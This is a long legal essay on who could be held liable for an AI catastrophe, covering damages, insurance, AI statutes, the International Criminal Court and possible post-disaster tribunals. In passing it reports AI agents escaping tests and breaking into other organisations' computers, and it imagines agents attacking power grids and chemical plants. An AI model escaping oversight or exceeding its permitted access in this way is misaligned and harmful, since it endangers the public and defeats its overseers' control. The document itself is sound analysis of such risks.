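Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court would award. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so a $100 billion award would be about 12% of the company's value. But that valuation is what investors would pay for its shares under good conditions, and an AI accident serious enough to justify the award might wipe out much of it. The damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe would be more than ten times the company's entire value.

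Smaller companies reach the limit of what they can pay sooner. Suppose a rival creates the same risks but could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected punitive damages would be $200 million instead of $1 billion. If eliminating the risk of catastrophe cost $300 million, the rival would save money by leaving the risk in place. Strict liability has the same weakness, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of its bill lists no duty to carry insurance.

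Weil proposes compulsory insurance. An insurer would want to inspect the developer's safeguards and could refuse to cover a dangerous model. But insurers price risks from past claims, and there is little history of AI claims. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. If nobody will sell the insurance, requiring it amounts to a ban. Some supporters might want that, but a ban ought to be a deliberate choice.

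Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if one frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest, in shares that depend on how risky each of them is. If a company caused $500 billion of damage and could pay only $200 billion, the others would owe the remaining $300 billion between them. Each company would therefore have a reason to watch its rivals and press them to be careful, and unlike most outsiders, it has the expertise to do so.

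American nuclear operators already have something similar. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident exhausts one reactor's insurance, the operators of all the others have to pay too, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The act also protects the operators by capping the industry's liability at that amount.

It seems unfair to make a careful company pay for its rival's recklessness, and adjusting the shares for risk only partly solves this. Companies would need permission to restrain one another without breaking competition law, and the largest might use that permission to keep newcomers out. The shared fund could also fail when victims needed it. A disaster caused by one company's model might lead governments to shut down similar models everywhere, and investors would then abandon the companies that were supposed to pay. Even if none of this happened, the whole industry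 probably couldn't pay $10 trillion.

### Fines under the new AI laws

Newer statutes aimed at frontier developers mostly penalise them for failing to disclose information or manage safety, so regulators can act before a disaster, but these statutes don't compensate anyone.

| Law | What can lead to a fine | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | Failing to publish a safety framework or follow it, making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
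| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar failures, including late incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | Breaching the duties on documentation, risk assessment and incident reporting, or refusing regulators information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

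A company with $30 billion in annual sales could owe $900 million in Europe, but only $1 million, or about 18 minutes of revenue, for a violation of California's SB 53. Publicity and the threat of further investigation probably matter more to such a company than the California fine. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI broke its own safety policies resembles what SB 53 forbids, but he is seeking penalties under the older and broader competition law. Those penalties are $2,500 per violation, so the SB 53 fine is 400 times as large.

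### Bills that would protect developers

Some politicians think developers already face too much liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in 2025 to protect developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI tools. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its limits, and it would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly. She argues that a doctor who knows a tool's limits is best placed to avoid the mistake. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, so the bill would mostly shift liability from developers to professionals. It also wouldn't protect OpenAI in a case like Hugging Face, where no professional was using the tool.

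Other supporters of limits want one national rule. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 said AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and called for a single national standard in place of "50 discordant state ones", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Satisfying fifty legislatures and fifty sets of juries is costly for a company. But an executive order can't abolish a state's negligence or nuisance law. Congress would have to do that, and if it did without creating a federal right to sue, victims could be left without a legal remedy.

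When Congress has restricted victims' right to sue, it has sometimes given them another way to get compensation. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market, it restricted those suits and set up a compensation fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose. Parents of an injured child can claim from the fund without proving that anyone was at fault. A similar fund for AI could cover moderate accidents, although a flat tax would give developers no reward for being careful.

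SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, goes furthest in protecting frontier developers. It would shield a developer from liability when its model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, so long as the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. Supporters argue that clear rules would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses keep using the technology. The Future of Life Institute's bill uses almost the same thresholds to impose liability. If a merely careless developer's model killed 100 people, the institute's bill would make the developer pay for all the harm, while the Illinois bill would let it pay nothing if it had published its safety reports.

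## Could the International Criminal Court try AI developers?

If a country shielded its own AI developers from liability, its decision would not bind the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for the gravest international crimes. The Court would have jurisdiction over some American and Chinese developers, even though neither the United States nor China has joined it. But the crimes it tries normally require much more than recklessness, so a developer who released a dangerous model hoping it would do no harm would almost certainly not be convicted.

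### Four crimes and only human defendants

The Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression (International Criminal Court, 2021, consolidated text). Most of these are a poor fit for an AI disaster. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and war crimes require an armed conflict. Only people who can direct a state's political or military action can commit aggression. Crimes against humanity are the most likely charge because they can happen in peacetime and to anybody.

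The Court tries only "natural persons" (human beings), so it could try a company's chief executive but not the company. Judges must read the definition of each crime strictly, without extending it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. The ban on analogy is a serious obstacle to prosecuting an AI developer, because many of the arguments for doing so are analogies.

### Where the Court has jurisdiction

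The American Society of International Law counted 125 member states of the Court in July 2025, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan. The Court normally has jurisdiction if the crime took place in a member state or if the accused is a citizen of one. It therefore has jurisdiction over a British engineer at a San Francisco company wherever she works, but over her American colleague only if the crime took place at least partly in a member state.

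The Court can have jurisdiction over a crime committed only partly in a member country, which matters a great deal for software. In 2018 its judges considered Myanmar, a non-member whose army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya people into Bangladesh, a member. They ruled that the Court had jurisdiction over the deportation because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh. By the same reasoning, a killing that begins with a decision in California and ends with a death in Berlin could count as happening partly in Germany, which is also a member.

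If everyone who died was in the United States and everyone responsible was an American working there, the Court would need the US government's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council. The Council has referred two countries that weren't members of the Court, Sudan (over Darfur) and Libya. But the United States and China can each veto a referral, and in 2014 China joined Russia in vetoing the referral of Syria.

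The Court must also defer to national courts, a principle called complementarity. It can't take a case that a country with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting, or has investigated and genuinely decided to drop. This applies to non-members too, so a genuine American investigation would prevent the Court from taking the case even if it ended without charges. The Court could still take the case if the investigation was a sham meant to protect the accused, or if it stalled because the country's judicial system had collapsed, which is conceivable after an AI catastrophe.

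Then somebody would have to arrest the accused. The Court has no police force, and the defendant must be present for the trial. An American executive could stay at home, and the US government would be unlikely to hand him over. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor and several of its judges. A warrant would still make it risky for him to visit member countries such as Britain, France and Japan, which is a real penalty for someone who runs a global company. But members don't always carry out arrests. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024, despite the Court's warrant for him.

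### A blackout in Germany

Suppose a Californian company's testers estimate a 5% chance that a new model's agents will break into power grids, and the company releases the model anyway. In January the agents shut down much of Germany's grid, and 5,000 people die in unheated homes and in hospitals without power.

The Court would probably have jurisdiction because the deaths happened in Germany, but German prosecutors would have priority. If they investigated and the United States refused to extradite anyone, the Court still could not take the case, because under the Statute a country is unable to prosecute only if its own judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable. Germany could avoid this problem by not pursuing the case itself and referring it to the Court.

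The ICC prosecutor would then have to prove a crime against humanity. The Statute lists acts such as murder and extermination, which become crimes against humanity when they form part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population". With 5,000 deaths across a country, "widespread" would be easy to prove. An "attack" would be harder to prove, because the Statute defines it as a course of conduct in which people commit several of the listed acts, in line with "a State or organizational policy to commit such attack".

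A company might well count as an organisation. In 2010, when the Court was deciding whether to investigate election violence in Kenya, two of the three judges thought that a private group could qualify if it could carry out such an attack. The third would have required something resembling a state. The policy requirement is harder to meet, because this company's policy was to release a product, and accepting a 5% risk of an attack is not a policy to commit one. Guidance that the member states adopted for the judges requires the organisation to actively promote or encourage the attack. Deliberate inaction can be enough in exceptional circumstances, but only if the organisation means to encourage the attack by doing nothing.

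The policy requirement could protect even people who behaved much worse. Suppose the managers learned on the first night what the agents were doing, but left them running for three more days to avoid embarrassment before a share sale, knowing that more people would die. A national prosecutor could consider murder charges. At the International Criminal Court, the managers could argue that they wanted to save the share sale and never to encourage an attack, and under the present wording they would have a good chance of winning.

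### Article 30 and practical certainty

Even if the prosecutor met the policy requirement, Article 30 of the Statute would probably defeat the original case. The article requires both "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The judges disagreed at first about whether this allowed convictions for recklessness. In 2007 a panel dealing with Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers, said that a person could have the necessary intent if he saw a risk and accepted it. In 2009 another panel rejected that view in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. Prosecutors had charged him as a participant in the crimes, relying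 partly on what his men had done on earlier campaigns. The panel refused to send that charge to trial because he had to be aware that the crimes were a virtually certain result, and his men's record did not prove that he was. The Court's appeal judges adopted the same standard of virtual certainty when they upheld Lubanga's conviction in 2014.

A 5% risk falls far short of that standard. Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe might help to prove recklessness in an American court, but they would help the defence in The Hague, because they show that the people who made them thought disaster was uncertain. The record of Marjorie Knoller's dogs helped to convict her of murder in California, but a similar record was not enough to send Bemba to trial as a participant.

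Bemba did go to trial as a commander who had failed to control his men, because Article 28 sets a lower standard for people in charge. A military commander can be guilty if he should have known about his troops' crimes. A civilian superior can be guilty if he "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that his subordinates were committing crimes or about to, and he failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. (The Court convicted Bemba in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him two years later, largely because they thought the trial judges had misjudged the steps he took.)

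The civilian standard is close to recklessness, and the alarm that OpenAI's staff received in June 2026 is the sort of information it describes. But Article 28 applies only if subordinates commit a crime within the Court's jurisdiction. An AI agent can't do that, because no law recognises it as having intent or knowledge. A prosecutor could ask the judges to treat a company's agents like a commander's soldiers, but the Statute forbids that sort of analogy.

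### Supplying people who commit atrocities

The Court could much more easily convict a developer who knowingly helped human killers. Suppose the government of a country that belongs to the Court is murdering members of an ethnic minority, and its police use a company's AI system to find victims. The company's executives read credible reports of the killings, discuss them and renew the contract. The attack and the policy behind it are the government's, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the company had a policy of its own.

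The prosecutor could use either of two provisions in Article 25. The first covers anyone who helps with a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by supplying the means. The executives would deny that purpose and say they only wanted the revenue. The second covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". The executives could be guilty under this provision even if they only wanted money.

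The Court has already convicted a supplier this way. In 2014 it found the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga guilty of contributing to murders and other crimes in the village of Bogoro, largely because he had helped arm the attackers. Katanga was on the same side as the killers, whereas a software company's links with its customer are usually looser. The judges would probably want proof that the executives knew what this particular customer intended, not just that they felt a vague unease about misuse. Similar arguments about knowledge decided the trials of several businessmen who had supplied wartime Germany. Employees would find it hard to argue that they were following orders, because Article 33 treats any order to commit a crime against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

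Providing the help as software would make little difference. In December 2025 the Court's prosecutor issued a policy on crimes that people commit or assist by digital means. According to ASIL, it affirms that the Rome Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* takes the policy as showing that the Statute is "technology-neutral". So a militia that killed patients by hacking a hospital would be no safer from prosecution than one that shelled it. But the policy doesn't expand the Court's jurisdiction, as Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* stresses. A prosecutor can't change Article 30, so the policy doesn't make the German blackout a crime.

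### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a crime called postericide, which she defines as "Intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity." As with drunk driving, a person could be guilty even if nobody died. People would commit the crime by creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. Her main examples concern climate change, but she lists AI among the technologies that could go catastrophically wrong.

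The philosopher Larry May's theory of international crime seems to exclude postericide. On his account, an attack normally harms humanity as a whole only when the attackers choose their victims as members of some smaller group, whereas extinction threatens everybody. McKinnon rejects this requirement, arguing that such crimes are terrible because of what they do to the victims' basic rights. Her view is more convincing, because it would be absurd if an international court could punish someone for endangering one ethnic group but not for endangering all of them.

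It is much less clear that postericide would catch AI developers. McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue for deciding when people may ignore exact probabilities and simply treat a danger as serious:

- The possible loss is massive.
- The likelihood is significant, because people understand how the loss would come about and the conditions for it are building up.
- Preventing it would not cost too much, given the size of the loss and other needs.

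Human extinction would plainly be a massive loss, but people who expect AI to cure diseases will dispute how much prevention would sacrifice. The likelihood requirement is the biggest obstacle, because McKinnon puts AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence and reliable theory. Since she wrote, AI agents have escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, which suggests that some of the conditions are building up. Still, an agent that reads files in a health ministry's portal is far less capable than one that can kill everybody, and experts disagree about the steps in between. Lawmakers set the alcohol limit for drivers by studying thousands of crashes. There are no such statistics for extinction, so a workable offence would probably need a measurable limit like Miotti's computing cap.

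McKinnon's description of recklessness would also cause problems. She says a reckless person is conscious that the danger is impermissible and imposes it anyway. Many AI executives would reply that they thought the danger was justified. An American jury could decide it wasn't, but read literally, McKinnon's description would make an executive innocent if he sincerely believed it was, however bad his reasoning. She leaves the details of the mental element to later work, and a drafter could fix this by letting the judges decide whether the danger was permissible.

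McKinnon also acknowledges that her proposal could backfire. Rich and powerful people might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, which could make extinction more likely. The new crime might also weaken international criminal law, which is already fragile. In The New Institute's interview *What is hope to you?*, she doubts that a working offence is "the real prize". She hopes the word "postericide" will shape how people think, as "genocide" has done even though most architects of genocide never come to trial.

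*International criminal law and the future of humanity* makes a related proposal for a crime of "omnicide", limited to the intentional destruction of humanity. It could apply to a doomsday cult that used AI to build a weapon, but not to a company that lost control of its model.

### Ecocide

States are already considering a crime with a lower mental threshold than Article 30 sets. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute. According to Stop Ecocide International's *June 2021* (2021), the definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by a person who knows there is a "substantial likelihood" that they will cause severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. The lawyer Llewellyn Botha, interviewed in Pinnock's *How war weaponises environmental destruction and the case for legal accountability* (2026), calls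 this a crime of endangerment. A person could be guilty of knowingly creating the danger even if the damage had not yet fully happened.

"Substantial likelihood" is much easier to prove than virtual certainty. A 50% risk would surely qualify, though a judge might hesitate over 5%. Unless the act was already unlawful, the prosecutor would also have to show that it was wanton, meaning done with "reckless disregard" for damage that would be "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated". This requirement would greatly help an AI developer's defence, since the industry expects enormous benefits. Opinio Juris' *A Tale of Two Definitions* (2023) names "wanton" as one of four elements that need strengthening. If AI development above some limit became illegal, a prosecutor could rely on "unlawful" instead and avoid the argument about benefits.

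The definition would also leave out many AI disasters because the damage must be to the environment. It would cover AI agents that opened the valves of chemical plants along the Rhine, if the people who released the agents knew this was substantially likely. It probably wouldn't cover the German blackout, in which people froze in their flats but the rivers weren't damaged. According to Stop Ecocide International's *An historic moment* (2021), the panel defined the environment to include the biosphere. A prosecutor could argue that humans are part of the biosphere, but the court would interpret an ambiguous definition in favour of the accused.

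Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the ecocide amendment in September 2024. It was still pending on 20 November 2026, according to Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (2026). The ICCBA, the bar association for lawyers who practise at the Court, reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo declared its support in October 2024, followed in 2025 by Nigeria, the Republic of Congo and Burundi. Burundi left the Court in 2017, so it has no vote. If the members can't reach consensus, adoption requires two-thirds of them, or 84 out of 125. In *Ecocide Question* (2026), Killean, Lentz and colleagues debate whether the definition is too broad and vague, and whether it suits the Court at all. Jojo Mehta, who runs the campaign, told The Brussels Times that it had "progressed at rocket speed" (*Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters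 new phase at international court*), which may be true by the standards of treaty-making.

Even if the Court's members adopted a new crime, the Court could try only some of the people accused of it. Under the Statute's amendment rules, it could not try the new crime if it was committed on the territory of a member state that had not accepted the amendment, or by that state's citizens. When the members added new war crimes in 2010 and 2017, they recorded their understanding that citizens of non-members had the same protection. If they did so again, an American executive could not face an ecocide charge unless the Security Council referred the case. Neither ecocide nor postericide could apply to anything a developer did before the new crime came into force.

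### Borrowing from the Court for an AI treaty

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, uses the Court as a model for enforcement, not as a place to try developers. He considers a hypothetical treaty that limits AI development, for example by capping computing power. Pearce thinks its drafters should study the ICC because private companies build most advanced AI, and the ICC enforces international obligations on someone other than a state. People who write about such treaties usually look to arms control, but governments build most nuclear and chemical weapons.

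Pearce would borrow the Court's principle of complementarity, so that each country could deal with its own developers first and an international body could step in if that country failed to. He also recommends the Rome Statute's detailed rules on cooperation, because a company might have its data centres in one country, its engineers in another and its directors in a third. Without international oversight, a company could break the rules in one country and sell the results elsewhere, which Pearce calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". He thinks the drafters could learn what to avoid from the Court's troubles over sovereignty and regional bias.

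Pearce concedes that the Court tries people, while an AI treaty would mostly have to deal with companies. He also concedes that the Court's crimes may reasonably seem far more heinous than training too large a model, and that it is often criticised even for the work it was meant to do. He thinks it unlikely that states would let an international criminal court judge dangerous AI development, and he assumes that they have already agreed on a treaty. Complementarity might also work worse for AI than he suggests, because a government may profit a great deal from a national AI champion that breaks the rules, whereas it seldom profits from massacres its citizens commit abroad. An international body would need the power to inspect data centres itself, because otherwise it could hardly tell whether a national investigation was genuine.

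### Do states have a duty to regulate?

Governments may already have a legal duty to control their AI developers. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, which they argue has become a general principle of international law. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that if AI might cause human extinction, states must regulate it, even though nobody knows the probability.

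The argument avoids the problem that defeats a prosecution under Article 30, which is that uncertainty protects the defendant. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not excuse a government's inaction. But the argument's legal basis is open to challenge. Druzin and his colleagues admit that the exact content of the principle is still in dispute, and some governments deny that it is binding law. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, which protects the right to life. The United States has ratified it, but has long denied that it owes the treaty's duties to people outside its territory, where most of an American model's potential victims live. A duty to regulate also doesn't specify how much regulation is enough, so the US government could point to its voluntary accord of September 2026 with the big AI companies and claim to have acted.

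Only the state would be responsible for breaching this duty, so no official or developer would go to prison for it. The claim would belong in a human rights court or the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. In July 2025, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, that court advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate, including by regulating private companies. Climate change was an easier case than AI would be, because the science was settled and treaties already covered it, and advisory opinions aren't binding. But the UN General Assembly could ask for one on AI, and neither the United States nor China has a veto there.

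## Could a new tribunal be set up after an AI disaster?

If the International Criminal Court can't try the people responsible for an AI disaster, governments could create a court that can, as they have done several times after wars and massacres. The countries where people died could do this by treaty without American or Chinese consent. But they would struggle to bring American or Chinese defendants to court, and could fairly convict them only of acts that were crimes when they were committed.

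### The "Berkeley trials"

In *Holly's basilisk*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, tells developers to expect such trials. She calls it "ghastly" to hope for a deadly warning shot, but imagines one that persuades the world to stop developing AI. A 10% chance of extinction would then feel real, she argues, and the public would want to punish those who had taken that chance. Developers would plead that no law forbade building superintelligence. Elmore answers that defendants at Nuremberg made the same plea, and that a world angry enough to halt AI would punish its makers in unprecedented ways, perhaps at "the Berkeley trials".

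She thinks the companies have been "writing their own prosecution" by warning about the danger while continuing their work. She accuses them of asking for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private. Her title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that tortures people who didn't help to build it. Some people in AI, she writes, fear being left out of a superintelligent future but assume that a pause would be safe for them. She warns that they will probably go to jail if a disaster comes first.

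A commenter below the essay offers developers a kind of bargain. If a pause comes soon, the commenter expects company leaders and employees to be "lauded as heroes" and would accept that, except for any complicity in war crimes. Ordinary law could deal with most other harms. If a serious catastrophe comes first, the commenter will be "in the streets" demanding an international tribunal. The commenter doesn't speak for any government, so developers could not rely on this offer.

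Elmore is mainly predicting how an angry public would behave, and public anger doesn't always lead to trials. After the 2008 financial crisis, American prosecutors sent only one Wall Street executive to prison, whereas Iceland jailed more than twenty bankers. She is also slightly wrong to say that the concept of crimes against humanity arose only after the Holocaust. In 1915, Britain, France and Russia accused the Ottoman government of "crimes against humanity and civilisation" over the massacres of Armenians. The peace treaty that would have let the Allies try those responsible never came into force.

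Hardly anyone else has written about a tribunal for AI developers. Pearce considers how to enforce an AI treaty, and McKinnon and *International criminal law and the future of humanity* propose new crimes, but they say much less about how to set up a court after a disaster. Lawyers who write about AI and international crimes mostly focus on soldiers and officials. In one scenario in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* (2026), an intelligence officer oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government uses it to round up a minority.

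### How earlier tribunals got their defendants

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union created the Nuremberg tribunal through the London Agreement of 8 August 1945, which 19 other Allied states later ratified, according to Military Wiki's *Nuremberg Charter*. The Allies were governing Germany after its unconditional surrender, so they didn't need a German government's consent. They also had nearly all the accused in custody. Later courts at Nuremberg got their authority from the Control Council, the Allied body that ran occupied Germany, according to Casebriefs.

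After the First World War, Germany recognised in the Treaty of Versailles that the Allies had the right to try its war criminals, according to a judgment in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*. It then refused to hand over the suspects. A German court in Leipzig tried twelve of the hundreds the Allies had named and acquitted half of them.

General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, set up a tribunal in Tokyo by proclamation in January 1946. Japan still had its own government, but it had accepted surrender terms that promised trials for war criminals.

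The UN Security Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993 by a resolution that bound every UN member. The tribunal had no police, and for years many suspects lived openly at home. Serbia handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, in 2001, when it badly needed American aid. Later Serbian governments wanted to join the European Union and gave up more suspects. Eventually, none of the 161 people the tribunal charged was on the run.

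Sierra Leone asked the UN for help after its civil war, and in 2002 the two signed a treaty creating a court. The court could arrest people inside the country, but its best-known defendant, Charles Taylor, was president of neighbouring Liberia. It gained custody of him only after he had lost power and Nigeria, where he was in exile, had handed him over.

The court that tried Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, took even longer. In 2006 the African Union authorised Senegal to prosecute him, but the court didn't open until 2013, and his conviction became final in 2017. Arinze-Onyia (2026), in *What Made the Extraordinary African Chambers Work?*, attributes the court's legitimacy to African states' existing commitment to prevent atrocities and to the consent of Chad and Senegal.

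| Tribunal | Legal basis | Custody of the accused | Consent of the home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg (1945) | Agreement among the Allied powers | The Allies already held nearly all of them | Not needed after unconditional surrender |
| Tokyo (1946) | Proclamation by the Allied commander | Occupying forces arrested them | Japan accepted trials when it surrendered |
| Yugoslavia (1993) | Security Council resolution | Arrests by peacekeepers; handovers under foreign pressure | Not needed, and often refused at first |
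| Sierra Leone (2002) | Treaty between the UN and Sierra Leone | Local arrests; Nigeria gave up Taylor | Sierra Leone agreed; Taylor's Liberia did not |
| Habré's court (2013) | African Union mandate and agreement with Senegal | Habré was living in Senegal | Chad agreed |
| Ukraine (not yet working) | Treaty between Ukraine and the Council of Europe | Nobody in custody; trials may go ahead without the accused | Russia rejects the tribunal |

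### The tribunal for Ukraine

Countries harmed by a foreign AI company would probably learn most from Ukraine's tribunal, because Ukraine has created it without controlling the defendants or getting their government's consent. The International Criminal Court can't try Russia's leaders for the crime of aggression, so in June 2025 Ukraine signed an agreement to create the tribunal with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. According to the Council of Europe's *About the Special Tribunal*, the tribunal's jurisdiction is based on Ukraine's own power to prosecute crimes on its territory. Russia calls the tribunal illegitimate, as Radio Svoboda's *Это соглашение* reports, but can't veto it.

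Progress on the special tribunal for Russian aggression against Ukraine has been slow. On 25 November 2026 Ukraine became the tenth state to complete its procedures for joining the committee that will run the tribunal, and work can't begin until at least sixteen have, according to h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026). The foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that 39 states and organisations were ready to take part, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch* quotes his appeal to hurry. The Netherlands has agreed to host the tribunal, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy signed the law on Ukraine's participation*. The first phase will only build a "skeleton", with elected judges and rules of procedure, according to the Office of the President of Ukraine's *Спеціальний трибунал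 щодо злочину агресії проти України*. Even that phase requires enough money to set up the tribunal and run it for a year, plus pledges for two more. The United States has made no commitment, which has raised fears of a shortfall, according to Investor.bg's *36 държави се присъединиха към Специалния трибунал за престъплението агресия срещу Украйна*.

The tribunal may try people who stay away, but anyone convicted in their absence can demand a retrial. The tribunal for Lebanon did the same after a bombing killed a former prime minister, Rafic Hariri, and more than twenty other people. Ukhorskiy, in *Justice for the crime of aggression*, says the Lebanon tribunal spent a billion dollars over fifteen years, convicted three people and never caught a fugitive. He still supports trials of absent Russians, because victims have told his organisation that taking part in legal proceedings matters to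 them.

AI executives would be easier to charge than Vladimir Putin in one respect, because they don't have the immunity of a serving head of state. The introduction to *Agreement Between The Council Of Eur. And Ukr* (2026) claims that the Statute of the special tribunal for Ukraine "explicitly removes head of state immunity", but the Statute itself requires the judge to suspend any case against a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister. Quénivet (2026) argues in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* that international law requires this.

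### If the company were American or Chinese

In the German blackout example, a Californian company's AI agents shut down the grid and 5,000 people die. To copy Nuremberg or Tokyo, Germany's allies would have to occupy the United States, which will not happen. Elmore's phrase "Berkeley trials" suggests Americans putting their own developers on trial, but the United States already has courts for that, as does China. After contaminated milk killed six babies in 2008, a Chinese court jailed a dairy company's former chairwoman for life, and the state executed two men who had helped to supply the milk.

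The United States or China could veto a Security Council tribunal like the one for the former Yugoslavia. In 2015 Russia vetoed one to try the people who shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. The Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens, prosecuted suspects under its own murder law instead. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence, but none of them has gone to a Dutch prison.

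The United States does support some tribunals. It voted to create the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, and in 2000 it handed over a Rwandan pastor living in Texas to the Rwanda tribunal. It would probably be less willing to hand over an American executive for decisions made in San Francisco. China would be at least as reluctant to let foreign judges examine one of its leading companies.

Germany could avoid a Security Council veto by making a treaty with the Council of Europe, as Ukraine did, or with the UN. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, approved the agreement behind Cambodia's Khmer Rouge court in 2003. The new court could use Germany's criminal jurisdiction, which already covers deaths in Germany that result from decisions made abroad. But the treaty would impose no duties on the United States or China. The court could try the chief executive in his absence, but the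 US government might sanction its judges, as it has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court.

The company would find it harder to stay out of reach, because it would have European customers and perhaps data centres. The founders of a new tribunal could let it try companies. In 2016 the Lebanon tribunal convicted a newspaper company of contempt of court. A European tribunal could fine the AI company and enforce the fine against its property in Europe. This would work better against an American company with a large European business than against a Chinese one that sold mostly at home.

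A reluctant government might also accept a compromise over where the trial takes place. After years of UN sanctions, Libya handed over two men accused of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, for trial by Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands. The court convicted one of them in 2001. But nobody could put the United States or China under the economic pressure that Libya faced.

Victims would most need an international tribunal if the company's home government were protecting the company, but the tribunal would then be least likely to get custody of the defendants.

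### Punishing people under a new law

If the tribunal did gain custody of the chief executive, its founders might want to charge him with recklessly developing superintelligence, although no law made that a crime when he did it.

Defendants at Nuremberg objected that no state had made aggressive war a crime and no statute had defined it or set a penalty. In the judgment, reproduced by PHDN, the judges replied that nullum crimen sine lege ("no crime without law") is "in general a principle of justice" and doesn't limit the power of states. They thought that sparing men who had attacked their neighbours in defiance of treaties, and must have known they were doing wrong, would be more unjust than punishing them. They also argued that aggressive war was already illegal because Germany had joined the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war. A later Nuremberg court, in a passage published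 by the Mazal Library, extended this reasoning to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Gallant (2009), in *Nuremberg, Tokyo, and Other Postwar Cases*, thinks the judges stated the law of their time correctly, since individuals did not yet have an international right to invoke the principle against a state. Steiner and Alston, in *Comment on the Nuremberg Trials*, observe that some of the rules the court applied were long established, while others were a significant development. An AI tribunal would have less law to build on than the Nuremberg judges did, because no treaty forbids training a dangerous model as the Kellogg–Briand Pact outlawed war.

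The Indian judge Radhabinod Pal rejected the Nuremberg reasoning at the Tokyo trial and would have acquitted every defendant. He argued that the Kellogg-Briand Pact had not made war a crime, because it left each country to decide when it was defending itself. He also thought the winners of a war could not invent a crime and apply it to the losers, and he called a trial under such a law "a sham employment of legal process". He accepted that Japanese troops had committed atrocities, but he did not think the prosecutors had proved that the defendants were responsible for them.

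Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher, conceded in 1947 that the London Agreement was retroactive but defended it anyway. He reasoned that justice forbids retroactive punishment but also demanded that those responsible for the Second World War be punished, and that the second demand took priority. It mattered to him that international law had already forbidden their acts, so the Agreement only added personal punishment. His argument might just extend to a developer who had broken a safety regulation that carried only a civil fine, but it would not cover one who had complied with every rule in force.

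The German jurist Gustav Radbruch argued in 1946 that a statute loses its force if it is intolerably unjust. On this view, an official who had murdered people could not use a Nazi law that permitted it as a defence. German courts later applied the idea to East German officials responsible for killings at the Berlin Wall. It doesn't help much with AI developers, because they would argue that no law prohibited what they did, and a court would have no unjust law to disregard.

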